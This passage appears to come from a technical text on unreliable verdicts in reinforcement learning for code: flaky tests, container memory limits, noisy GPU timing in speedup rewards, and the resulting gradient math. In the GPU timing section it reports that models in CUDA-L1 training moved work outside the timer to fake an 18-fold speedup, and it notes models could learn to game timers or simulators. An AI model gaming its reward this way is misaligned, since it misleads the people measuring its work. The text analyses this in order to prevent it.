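With 50 tests and f = 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%, so the suite rejects about one correct program in twenty. With 500 tests, it rejects 39% of correct programs.

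Independent test failures are close to the worst case. If all 50 tests fail together because they share a database that sometimes doesn't start, the suite rejects only 0.1% of correct programs. Most suites probably fall between these two cases.

Extra tests have the opposite effect on faulty programs. If only one test can catch a bug, and does so on 80% of runs, the suite accepts the faulty program 20% of the time. With three such independent tests, the rate falls to 0.2³ = 0.8%. Flakiness in a large suite therefore tends to cause more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances.

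The reward can instead be the share of tests passed, as Roitman describes. A correct program that spuriously fails one of 50 tests then gets 0.98 instead of 0. In GRPO, the benefit depends on the other programs' rewards. Suppose four of eight programs are correct, the other four pass 60% of the tests, and one correct program fails one test by chance. That program's advantage falls from +1 to −0.77 with the all-or-nothing reward, but only to +0.92 with the share of tests passed.

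If all eight programs are correct, using the share of tests passed as the reward doesn't protect against spurious failures under GRPO. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a program that scores 0.98 while the other seven score 1 gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. RLOO, a related method that compares each program's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give that program an advantage of only −0.02. At the error rate above, the chance that at least one of the eight programs has a spurious failure is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

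Partial credit also has a drawback unrelated to flaky tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards on three models and found no reliable gain from rewarding the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, it raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 40.6% to 40.9%, but lowered the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 57.6% to 55.6%. One reason is that a program can pass many tests with a bad method. In their example, a brute-force solution passes 84% of the tests before it times out, so it gets a higher reward than a program that takes the right approach but has a small mistake. In 57% of the 392 tasks they examined on which no sampled program passed every test, the update favored a program with an unproductive approach while penalizing one that was close to correct.

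These experiments were about sparse rewards, so they don't show whether partial credit would help more when the tests are flaky. A team with flaky tests should still repair them first, because changing the reward also changes what the model learns from every partly correct program.

### Measured rates in training sets and benchmarks

Published figures for coding tasks range from about 0.1% to 9%, partly because the studies count different things. SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench are collections of training tasks built from changes to public Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is the 500-task benchmark discussed in the second section.

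| Tasks | Source | Stability check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Li, Wang and colleagues | 3 reruns | 6.8% of candidate tasks discarded |
| SWE-rebench | Li, Wang and colleagues | 3 reruns | 9.4% of candidate tasks discarded |
| SWE-bench Verified | Ding and colleagues | 3 runs of each stored patch | 2 of 1,929 verdicts unstable (0.1%), both on one of 200 tasks |

People had already screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which probably explains much of the difference. The patches Ding and colleagues reran also came from only three projects. For a new, automatically collected training set, 7% to 9% of tasks is the better first guess.

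Even that may be too low, because three runs miss most rare failures. A test that fails on 10% of runs passes three in a row 73% of the time. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stricter screen of SWE-rebench, with 50 runs per task. This was one of several filters that together reduced the collection from 21,336 tasks to 7,249. Others removed tasks with, for example, unclear descriptions or very large changes, so the reduction alone is weak evidence of how common flaky tests are.

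Ding and colleagues also tested whether a slow processor changes verdicts. They ran every patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. The majority verdict differed for only two patches, the same two that had been unstable with four processors. A run took about 21 seconds on average, and none of the 11,574 runs reached its time or memory limit. The slowdown presumably had so little effect because the tests had plenty of time, and the textbook's 3-second limit would have given a very different result.

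Changes to the environment altered more verdicts than repetition did. When Ding and colleagues used rebuilt container images, 16 verdicts (0.83%) changed. Their reruns differed from the original archive on 23 verdicts (1.19%). Nine of those differences came from the blocked web address and seven from a revised list of required tests. The other seven, all on one task, disappeared on a second machine, and nobody established why.

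None of these changes affected which agent in the archive scored best, because the top agent led the runner-up by 13 tasks. In training, every verdict goes into an update, so each changed verdict can affect the model.

### Screening tasks before training

Most coding tasks contain *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the unfixed code and should pass after the fix, and *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass before the fix and should still pass after it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of coding rewards by the developers of the Qwen models, requires a verifier to fail on the faulty project and pass on the repaired one. To screen for flakiness, a team repeats this check many times. The reference solution must pass every test on every run, and the unfixed code must fail every fail-to-pass test on every run.

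The number of runs determines which flaky tests the screen can find. Fifty runs will almost certainly reveal a test that fails 10% of the time, but they have only a 39% chance of revealing one that fails 1% of the time. For the suite of 50 tests that each fail 0.1% of the time, fifty runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure. However, only two or three of the tests will have failed, and removing them lowers the suite's false rejection rate only from 4.9% to about 4.6%. Removing tests works well when a few of them are very unstable, but if the whole suite is slightly unstable, the tests probably share a cause, and the team should look for it in the environment.

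Repeating a failed run until it passes doesn't screen out tasks with flaky tests. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries failed runs of the reference solution up to ten times. If the reference solution passes only 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of passing at least one of ten runs. The task then enters the training set, and 70% of correct answers to it receive no reward.

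A team can repair an unstable test, remove it or put it in *quarantine*, which means that the harness still runs the test and logs the result but leaves it out of the reward. Quarantine uses some processor time but lets the team see whether a later repair has worked. Removing or quarantining a pass-to-pass test slightly weakens the protection against new bugs. An unstable fail-to-pass test is a bigger problem because it may be the only test that checks the requested change. The median task in the benchmark that Jha and colleagues built at Meta has exactly one fail-to-pass test. If such a test can't be repaired, the team has to remove the task.

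The screen should process patches the same way training does. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes revalidating tasks by submitting patches through the extraction and grading steps used in training, with the grader in a separate environment. It also makes sense to run the screen under normal server load, and to shuffle the tests if the training harness may do so.

#### The screen in REAP

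Jha and colleagues rebuild their benchmark regularly, so they can't inspect each task by hand. Their pipeline, REAP, starts with only those tests that passed their last run on the main version of the code and that Meta has not listed as disabled or flaky. A language model then removes tests unrelated to the change. The remaining tests go through the three runs described earlier, of which only the third counts. Finally, REAP compares the log with known patterns of infrastructure failure, such as sandbox errors, and drops any match.

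They first tried the opposite order, running every candidate test once before the language model judged its relevance. Single runs let in tests that had failed for reasons such as a lack of memory, and repeating every run would have been too slow. Checking relevance first left few enough tests to run three times each, and the benchmark grew from 108 tasks to 132.

The procedure uses only the last of its three runs, although a genuine fail-to-pass test would fail in all three. Requiring all three to fail would exclude more unrelated flaky tests and lose hardly any good ones. The procedure also never repeats the tests on the changed code, since it relies on the last recorded pass. A test that passes on the changed code only 90% of the time could get through if nobody had listed it as flaky, and it would reject one correct answer in ten.

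#### Correct answers that differ from the reference

Running the reference solution repeatedly doesn't show whether other correct solutions will pass. Following a published training tool, Ding and colleagues built a grader for tasks in the programming language Go, with no network access and only the software packages the reference solution needs. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks they selected. But of 15 other patches that the original grader had accepted, six failed on every run because they needed missing packages or versions. All six passed once the grader had them. The researchers chose tasks where they expected this problem, so 6 out of 15 is not an estimate of how common it is.

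Their remedy is to replay several models' patches that the original grader accepted, whenever a team changes the grader. This requires processor time but no new labels.

Some tests reject correct answers in every environment, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the task never mentions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym in which 55% of the judged tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. The three reruns by Li, Wang and colleagues excluded only 6.8% of SWE-Gym candidates. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that persistent errors are a much larger problem in SWE-Gym than flaky tests. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the originals.

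### Anthropic's experiment with container limits

Agents that work in a container can run out of resources before any test starts. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) measured the effect of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity. Anthropic had noticed that up to 6% of tasks failed on its own servers because of container errors, and that its scores did not match the official leaderboard.

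The cause was how Anthropic's servers enforced the recommendations. Software that runs containers has two settings: a guaranteed amount that it reserves, and a *kill limit* beyond which it stops the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. If a task came with 2 gigabytes of memory and the agent briefly needed 2.1, the software stopped the container. The official leaderboard used a provider that allows such peaks.

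Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, and kept the Claude model, the agent software and the tasks the same. These are the results it reports for three of the settings:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement (1×) | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommendation (3×) | 2.1% | within noise of the baseline (p = 0.40) |
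| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

Raising the resources from 1× to 3× prevented crashes but hardly changed the score. Most of the agents that crashed under the strict setting were not heading toward a correct solution, so they still failed when the container survived. The score could still have improved by an amount too small to distinguish from noise.

Between the 3× cap and no cap, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing the standard Python packages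 for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others program the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. A generous limit makes the task easier because both approaches can succeed.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems, with 10 samples each, and varied the memory up to five times the baseline. The score was 1.54 percentage points higher at the top setting than at the baseline. Anthropic gives no significance test for this difference, but the score rose with every increase in memory.

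Anthropic ran evaluations under the six settings but did not train a model under them, so the experiment doesn't show how much container errors harm learning. In training, every crash scored as a failure would lower the probability of the actions the agent had taken before it. If most of those attempts were going to fail anyway, the damage would be smaller than the 5.8% error rate suggests. Tight limits would also reward agents for using few resources, which may or may not be what the team wants.

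The agent made new attempts each time, as in the benchmark runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, so the results mix changes in the solutions with changes in the verdicts. Ding and colleagues reran fixed patches and found that processor capacity made almost no difference. This suggests setting separate limits for the agent's work and for grading. The agent's container needs a carefully chosen limit because the limit is part of the task. The grading container can have much more memory and time, unless the tests also check efficiency.

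### Choosing the guaranteed resources and the kill limit

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately for each task, and choosing the gap so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount (for example, 6 gigabytes for a task guaranteed 2) met this condition and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. The right factor may differ for other sets of tasks, so a team has to measure it.

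When containers' memory limits are higher than their guaranteed memory, a shared server can run out of memory even if every container stays within its limit. Suppose a machine with 64 gigabytes runs 30 containers, each with a guarantee of 2 gigabytes and a limit of 6. The guarantees add up to only 60 gigabytes, but if enough containers grow toward their limits at the same time, the machine runs out, and the operating system may stop a container that is well below its own limit. Whether an attempt is killed then depends on how much memory the other containers use. The team can reduce this risk by running fewer containers per machine, and it should log the machine's free memory with each kill.

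The log should also record whether a test failed or its container was killed. *MONA* (2025), a study of reward hacking, gave a reward of −1 when the test environment failed, which did little harm because this happened "essentially never". *ExecCritic* (2026) trains an agent to write tests. If an operational error affects any of the programs used to judge those tests, the training code excludes the whole attempt from training and from the group's statistics. This is fairer to the agent than a penalty, but sometimes the program itself causes its container to be killed, for example by allocating memory without end.

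Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's calibration method. Its maintainers ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, then chose a reasonable setting that did not affect the final scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed the maximum length.

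The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks that were flaky or badly specified, and removed eight. Only two of the eight had unresolved quality or compatibility problems; the others were too easy, had public solutions or led models to refuse. So flaky tasks were mostly worth repairing, although each task in a training set of thousands may not get that much attention.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how a change affects old results. The first number changes when the tasks or the agents' resources change, which means agents must run again. The second changes when only the verifier changes, so stored attempts only need regrading. The third changes when old results remain valid. A training team could label its environments the same way. If it repairs a flaky test, it can regrade stored patches to see how many rewards were wrong, but if it raises the agents' memory limit, the old attempts no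 longer show what the model would do.

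## Rewarding measured speed

A correct program that takes twice as long to test on a busy server still passes if the time limit is generous. A generous limit doesn't help when the task is to make a program faster, because the harness then computes the reward from the run time, and a timing error of a few percent can change the reward.

KernelBench, a common benchmark for this kind of work, has 250 tasks. In each, the model is given neural-network code written with the PyTorch library and has to write a faster *GPU kernel*, a program that runs on a graphics processor and is unrelated to Lean's kernel. The harness checks the new program's output, times both programs and computes the *speedup*, which is the original code's run time divided by the new program's. The reward may be the speedup itself, or a fixed amount for reaching a threshold such as 1.1.

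### Why the same program takes different times

Processors change their clock frequency as they heat up. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) ran one matrix multiplication continuously on several GPUs. Two low-power models held their top frequency for only a few seconds and then slowed down, while the larger cards did not. On the low-power models, a kernel timed in the first seconds would look faster than the same kernel timed a minute later. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, therefore runs a heavy computation before timing to bring the chip to the frequency it can sustain.

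Two GPUs of the same model can also differ in speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) found a 9% variation in performance across identically configured GPUs in one cluster. The operators had set them all to 1,530 MHz, but they ran at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz. Run time correlated strongly with the actual frequency (−0.97) and much less with temperature (0.46), so frequency is more useful to log. *ClusterBench* (2026) attributes such differences to small variations in manufacturing. If a harness times the reference on one GPU and the new program on another, this variation alone can make the new program look almost 1.1 times as fast.

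The first run of a program is often slow because the system is still compiling and loading it, and later runs may be unrealistically fast because their data is already in the processor's cache. *CuAsmRL* (2025), which trains a model to reorder GPU instructions, does 100 warm-up runs, then 100 timed ones, and clears the L2 cache between runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) clears a 256-megabyte buffer before every timed run.

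Other jobs on the same GPU can cause much larger errors. In *KREX*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed timing jobs with eight sharing each GPU, and the reported times rose to between 1.5 and 3.2 times those measured alone. One agent had written several versions of a kernel that differed in speed by a few percent. Run alone, the fastest took 49.0 microseconds and the second fastest 50.3. On shared GPUs, they took 53.9 and 49.3 respectively, so the agent would have kept the slower one. Sharing reversed six of the ten pairwise rankings of these versions. Repeating the measurements under the same load doesn't solve this, because other jobs mostly add time, and they add different amounts to different candidates.

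GPUs also work *asynchronously*. The main processor sends them work and continues without waiting for the result, so a harness that stops its clock before the GPU has finished may measure only how long it took to send the work. The harness also has to let earlier work from other jobs finish before it starts the clock, and Feng and colleagues note that a busy main processor can delay the sending. Models can learn to exploit these gaps in timing. In early training for the CUDA-L1 system, 82 of 250 programs moved work outside what the timer measured, producing a false overall speedup of 18 times.

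A true speedup can also differ between processor models. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimized kernels on NVIDIA's A100, where the median speedup was 1.42. The same kernels had a median speedup of 1.34 on the H20 and 1.18 on the RTX 3090. If a training pool mixes GPU models, the same kernel can pass a speedup threshold on one machine and fail it on another, even when both timings are accurate.

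Some errors grow with the run time and others have a fixed size. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, write the observed time of a test as

observed = true × (1 + proportional error) + fixed error.

A processor running 3% slow causes an error in proportion to the running time, while a delay in starting the program causes a fixed one. In a comparison of old and new timings of the same programs, the fixed error was about 53 milliseconds. The dataset's original tests took 88 milliseconds on average, so this error could easily hide a real improvement. Longer tests help because the fixed error is a smaller share of their total time.

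### How often luck crosses a threshold

Suppose the reference program takes exactly 100 milliseconds, and the model's program is a copy with the variables renamed, so its true speedup is 1. The harness times the copy once, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5%, and gives a reward of 1 if the measured speedup is at least 1.1.

To pass, the program must record at most 100/1.1 = 90.9 milliseconds. This is 9.1% below its true time, or 1.82 standard deviations, which happens with probability 3.45%. If the model writes eight such programs for one task, the chance that at least one passes is

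1 − (1 − 0.0345)⁸ ≈ 24.5%.

About one group in four therefore contains a winning program that has improved nothing. That program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct proof in a group of eight. On average, the fastest of the eight programs appears to take 92.9 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1.08.

The example is optimistic because it treats the reference's time as known. If the harness also times the reference once for each candidate, with the same 5% error, the chance of passing rises to 8.9% for one program and to about 53% for at least one program in a group of eight.

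Choosing the best of several noisy timings favors programs whose timings were fast by chance, and the bias grows with the number of timings. In the original example, an agent that times one unchanged program 20 times has an even chance of seeing a speedup of 1.1 at least once. Timing the winner again removes most of this bias, as long as the new result replaces the old one. A program with no gain has a 0.12% chance of passing two independent timings, and the chance that at least one of eight such programs passes both is just under 1%.

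If all the programs' run times vary equally, each program is equally likely to benefit from timing noise, and the effects mostly cancel out over many updates. They don't cancel if some programs' run times vary more than others'. A program with no real speedup and a 10% timing error passes the same threshold 18% of the time, about five times as often as one with a 5% error. A threshold on a single timing could therefore train a model to write programs with unpredictable speed, although none of the training studies discussed here tested for this.

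A lucky timing can also affect training beyond the update in which it is first used. CUDA-L1 stores successful programs with their scores and shows two of them to the model in later prompts, favoring high scores. A program with an inflated score could therefore serve as an example many times.

### Thresholds against continuous speed rewards

A threshold filters out small differences in measured speed, including most of the noise, but it also filters out real differences, so speedups of 1.5 and 3 earn the same reward. Noise still affects the reward near the threshold. A program with a true speedup of 1.05 passes the 1.1 threshold on about 18% of single timings, and one with a true speedup of exactly 1.1 passes half the time.

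A continuous reward distinguishes a speedup of 1.5 from one of 3, but it also gives different rewards to equally fast programs. In the group of eight copies, all eight measured speedups differ slightly. Under GRPO, the copy with the highest measured speedup gets an advantage of about +1.6 on average. This figure is almost the same whether the timing error is 5% or 0.5%, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales up even tiny differences. With the threshold, about three-quarters of these groups would have had eight equal rewards and therefore no effect.

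Chambon and colleagues leave out this division, partly so that a single timing fluctuation doesn't dominate a group. Without it, a timing error of 0.5% would give the luckiest copy an advantage of only about +0.007, while a program that was really twice as fast as seven others would get +0.875.

Another option is to transform the speedup before adding it to the reward. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for correctness plus a bonus of 0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², capped at 1.5. A measured speedup of 1.05 earns a bonus of only 0.002, a speedup of 2 earns 0.375, and a speedup of 4 reaches the cap. The curve is nearly flat around 1, so copies that measure slightly faster by luck gain little, and the cap limits the effect of extreme errors. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) adds the speedup directly to the reward, so a false speedup of 10 would count in full unless another part of the system caught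 it.

Two training studies compared stepped and continuous rewards, and the stepped ones did better in both. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of −1 for a wrong kernel and 1 for a correct one. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats torch.compile, PyTorch's optimizing compiler, by the same margin. With this reward, 96.8% of the final kernels were faster than torch.compile, compared with 60.4% when the reward was the raw speedup. The geometric mean speedup over torch.compile was 2.11 with the stepped reward and 1.25 with the raw-speedup reward.

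The gap is probably too large for noise alone to explain. Dai and colleagues point out that a raw speedup reward favors easy tasks, since some tasks allow a speedup of 20 and others only 1.2. Their evaluation also keeps each agent's fastest solution from up to 200 turns, which inflates the share of kernels slightly faster than the baseline but can't explain a typical speedup of 2.11.

Chambon and colleagues trained models to write programs for competition problems and ranked each program by speed among human solutions. For different rewards, the table shows how often a single attempt by their 7-billion-parameter model was correct and at least as fast as the median human solution.

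| Reward | Correct and in the fastest half |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 18.0% |
| Average run time, longer tests | 21.7% |
| Correctness, then continuous rank | 24.3% |
| Correctness, then rank in steps | 27.5% |
| Correctness, then a threshold at the fastest 30% | 29.8% |
| One threshold for correctness and speed together | 31.3% |

They believe that steps help by removing some of the timing noise before it reaches the update. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a threshold at the fastest 30% also resembles their evaluation measure. Differences of less than about 2 percentage points between single training runs could be chance, so the last two rows are too close to rank.

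A harness should also combine many timings before it applies a threshold. In a simulation by Chambon and colleagues, one program was 20% slower than another on 35 short tests with fixed errors. Checking whether each program's slowest test stayed under a time limit was little better than guessing which was faster, even with the best possible limit. Counting the tests on which each program was faster worked clearly better because it used all 35 measurements.

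### How training systems measure speed

Published systems differ greatly in how much they measure. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) measures the least of the four in this table.

| System | Timing | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* | Median of 5 runs | Logarithm of the speedup over a sequential program, capped at a speedup of 16 |
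| Dai and colleagues, CUDA Agent | Warm-up, then the average of repeated runs, on a pool of 128 H20 GPUs | Steps with a 5% margin |
| Chambon and colleagues | Isolated runs on a separate processor cluster, about 120 speed tests per problem | Threshold on the rank among human solutions |
| Li and colleagues, CUDA-L1 | 30 minutes per candidate on an A100 that no other job is using | Speedup, rounded toward 1 |

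Five runs can be enough for the first system because it compares GPU programs with sequential ones. Those speedups are often large, so an error of 5% hardly matters.

CUDA-L1 has the most elaborate protocol. Each round runs the reference and the candidate in random order, so that neither always benefits from a warm cache. A measurement lasts 30 minutes, enough for between tens of thousands and a million rounds. The harness divides the results into seven buckets and takes the median of their averages. It discards the measurement if the variance between buckets exceeds 0.005, and it rounds the speedup toward 1 to two decimals, so 1.118 becomes 1.11. If a speedup is above 3 or more than twice the previous record, a second GPU of the same model has to reproduce it to within 10%. The final evaluation has its own 20-minute protocol and counts only speedups above 1.01 as improvements.

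The variance limit of 0.005 is fairly loose. It allows a standard deviation of 0.07, and the median of seven such averages would still have an error of about 0.03. A training reward of 1.02 near the limit would therefore mean little, though most measurements with so many rounds are presumably much better. Timing also takes a lot of compute, at four GPU-hours for a group of eight candidates. The second GPU is a good defense against absurd results, but it isn't used to recheck a reward of 1.1 that came from noise.

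Using the median run time protects against occasional interruptions, though neither the median nor the mean corrects for a slowdown that lasts the whole session. KernelBench's original protocol uses the mean, because its run times had a standard deviation below 3% of the mean. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that times measured in long agent runs did not reliably stay below that limit, and switched to the median of times measured on a dedicated GPU.

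Running the reference alongside each candidate helps with slow sessions, because both programs slow down together. Chambon and colleagues compare candidates with many stored human timings, which would take a lot of compute to repeat every time, so they rerun some of the human programs and use the results to convert the stored times to the cluster's current speed. This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. Moving the timing off the training machines mattered even more, because the rank of an unchanged program had shifted there by an average of 41.2 percentage points between runs.

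Dedicated GPUs are expensive mainly because they sit idle. In a typical job measured by Feng and colleagues, the timed part took 0.22 of 2.6 seconds, and starting up and compiling took most of the rest. Their system lets jobs share a GPU but pauses the others while one is timing its kernel. It completed up to 3.4 times as many jobs as reserving the GPU for each whole job. Sharing inflated the measured time by at most 0.30% for 95% of kernels longer than 10 milliseconds, and by at most 3.90% for 95% of those longer than 0.1 milliseconds. An error of 3.90% takes up most of a 5% margin.

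### Setting the margin from an unchanged program

A team can measure its timing error by submitting the reference program as if it were the model's answer. The true speedup is then 1, so any deviation from 1 is timing error. The test has to use the full protocol, on all the machines in the pool and under normal training load. Two hundred timings taken in one quiet hour would make the margin of error look too small.

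Suppose the team accepts a false winner in 1% of groups of eight. Each program can then have at most a 0.126% chance of passing by luck. The team submits 20 reference programs 250 times each over a week and sorts the 5,000 measured speedups. About six should lie above the threshold, so the team sets it at the sixth-highest value. At 2.6 seconds per job, this takes less than four hours of GPU time. With only 1,000 timings, the threshold would depend on the one or two luckiest runs.

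If the errors are normally distributed, the allowed time must be about 3 standard deviations below the reference's. For a single timing with a 5% error, the threshold must be 1.18, well above the 1.1 in the earlier example. By the same rule, a 5% margin is enough when the error of the final, averaged timing is below about 1.7%. Real timing errors often include rare large values, so the sorted results are a safer guide than the formula.

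More repetitions reduce the error only up to a point. If single runs vary by 5% within a session and the machine's speed varies by 1.5% between sessions, the average of 25 runs has an error of √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8%, and 400 runs lower it only to about 1.5%. If the harness instead alternates 25 runs of the candidate with 25 of the reference, the variation between sessions cancels, and the error of the speedup is about √2 × 1% = 1.4%. The threshold could then be about 1.045.

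A real speedup of 1.045 would fail half the time, and a program would need a speedup of about 1.075 to pass almost always. If most improvements in the training tasks are smaller than that, the team needs better timing or longer inputs, since a lower threshold would mainly let more programs pass because of timing noise.

Short programs need a larger margin than long ones because of the fixed errors, so it makes sense to sort the reference timings by run time and set a threshold for each range. The team should also submit a program with a known gain, such as one that does 20% less of the same work, to confirm that real improvements pass. Slipping an unchanged reference into every few hundred training jobs then shows whether a new driver or a hot summer has made the margin too small. (A margin around a time limit on a proof serves a different purpose, because there the speed itself earns nothing.)

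### Instruction counts and simulated processors

A harness can count the instructions a program executes instead of timing it. Like Lean's heartbeats, this count barely changes on a busy machine. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses instruction counts for this reason. It compares programs within a group, on inputs chosen to separate efficient algorithms from inefficient ones. It takes the logarithm of the counts because a few programs execute far more instructions than the rest.

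Instruction counts work well for comparing programs that use different algorithms. A program that compares every pair of 100,000 numbers executes far more instructions than one that sorts them first, and is slower on any processor. Counts work less well when the algorithm is the same. Adding up a large table row by row takes about as many instructions as adding it up column by column, but if the computer stores the table by rows, the second program keeps waiting for data from main memory and can be several times slower. Instruction counts also exclude time spent waiting for a disk or another thread. A program that divides its work among eight cores may execute slightly more instructions and still finish much sooner, so a reward based on counts would penalize it.

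Exact repeatability still requires pinning. A different compiler produces different instructions, and some mathematical libraries choose their code according to the processor they find.

A simulated processor covers more of these effects. A simulator such as gem5 models the caches and the order in which instructions finish, and reports how many clock cycles the program would take. With the same program, input and settings, it should report the same number on any host machine. This removes the kind of error that Chambon and colleagues cite from PIE, a dataset of program improvements, where ordinary timings made identical code appear 1.91 times faster. But detailed simulation can be thousands of times slower than running the program. At a factor of 1,000, a test that takes a tenth of a second would take 100 seconds, making it hard to simulate every answer in a training run.

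The simulated time is also only as accurate as the simulator's model of the processor. Manufacturers don't publish every detail of how their chips fetch data in advance or predict branches, and simulators usually leave out heat and changes in clock frequency. The resulting errors recur on every run, so a model trained on simulated times could learn to write programs that are fast only in the simulator.

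A team that trains on counts or simulated cycles can check for this by periodically timing a sample of programs on real hardware and comparing the two rankings. If the rankings agreed early in training but agree less later, the model has probably started to lower the count in ways that don't make its programs faster.

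## Working out what unstable verdicts do to a policy-gradient update

Timeouts, flaky tests, solver instability and timing errors all make the model's reward differ from the one the reference verdict would give. Some of these errors only slow training down, while others give the model an unintended preference. The difference depends mainly on whether the errors affect all answers to a prompt equally.

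### The gradient of a random verdict

Let V be the verdict on answer y to prompt x, scored as 1 for accepted and 0 for anything else. The acceptance probability q(x, y) is then the average of V over many runs of the checker. If the model writes y with probability π(y|x), its expected reward is

J = E[V] = E[q(x, y)],

where the average runs over the prompts and the model's answers. To see how J changes with the model's parameters, differentiate it and use the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. Changing the parameters changes how often the model writes an answer but not that answer's q, so

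∇J = E[q(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)].

The training loop has no access to q, so it samples an answer, runs the checker once and uses V ∇log π(y|x) as its gradient estimate. Because V averages to q for each answer, the estimate is correct on average. Training on single random verdicts therefore maximizes the chance that a sampled answer passes one run of the checker. This is the same as maximizing correctness when verdicts are perfect, but the two goals can differ when verdicts contain errors, depending on which answers the errors affect.

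The derivation assumes that an answer's q doesn't depend on what else the model writes. This assumption can fail on shared servers. If the model starts to write longer proofs, checking them may slow down other checks, which lowers q for all proofs near the time limit. The estimate leaves this effect out, so the update doesn't discourage long proofs for slowing down other checks.

Random verdicts also add variance. For a single parameter, write g for its entry in ∇log π(y|x). Then

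variance of Vg = variance of qg + E[q(1 − q)g²].

The last term comes from the checker, and it is zero if every q is 0 or 1.

How much unstable verdicts matter depends on how often the model solves the problem. Suppose it succeeds half the time, and the checker accepts correct proofs on 98% of runs and never accepts wrong ones. The variance of the verdict is about 0.250, of which the checker contributes 0.0098, or 4%. The rest comes from the model being right on some attempts and wrong on others. If the model solves the problem every time, all the variance comes from the checker.

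### Constant error rates

Suppose the checker accepts every wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects every correct one with probability ρ₁. Let R\* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cai and colleagues show that the expected reward is then

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R\* + ρ₀.

The constant ρ₀ at the end has no effect on the gradient. Probabilities add up to 1, so a reward that is the same for every answer can't make some answers more likely than others on average. What remains is

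∇J = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × the gradient for correct rewards.

If a time limit rejected 3% of correct proofs regardless of their content, the expected gradient would keep its direction but be 97% as large, and a slightly higher learning rate would make up for it. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, also preserves the direction. With or without verdict errors, this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K for a group of K answers, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

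*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) studies the same factor under the name Youden's index. If it is zero, the verdicts contain no information about correctness and the model drifts. If it is negative, the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, and training makes the model worse. A sound proof checker has ρ₀ = 0, so its factor is 1 − ρ₁, which is never negative and is zero only if the checker rejects every correct proof.

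A smaller gradient can also change where training ends if the loss includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The errors weaken the reward's pull, but the penalty stays as strong as before. For one prompt and a policy that can take any form, the best compromise multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by

e^((1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model is correct 20% of the time and β = 0.5, training with perfect verdicts leads to 65% correct answers, while a false rejection rate of 30% leads to only 50%. With β = 0.04, both figures exceed 99.99%.

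This helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that GRPO with a fixed penalty settles at a lower accuracy when verdicts are noisy. Rad and colleagues find that, without the penalty, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. When the penalty is weak, the proven loss in accuracy can be far too small to measure.

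### Error rates that differ between prompts

Proofs of one theorem may take two seconds to check and proofs of another 50 seconds, so the same time limit affects them differently. El Mansouri and colleagues allow ρ₀ and ρ₁ to depend on the prompt. The gradient for each prompt still has the right direction, but its size depends on that prompt's factor, so training gives more weight to problems with reliable verdicts.

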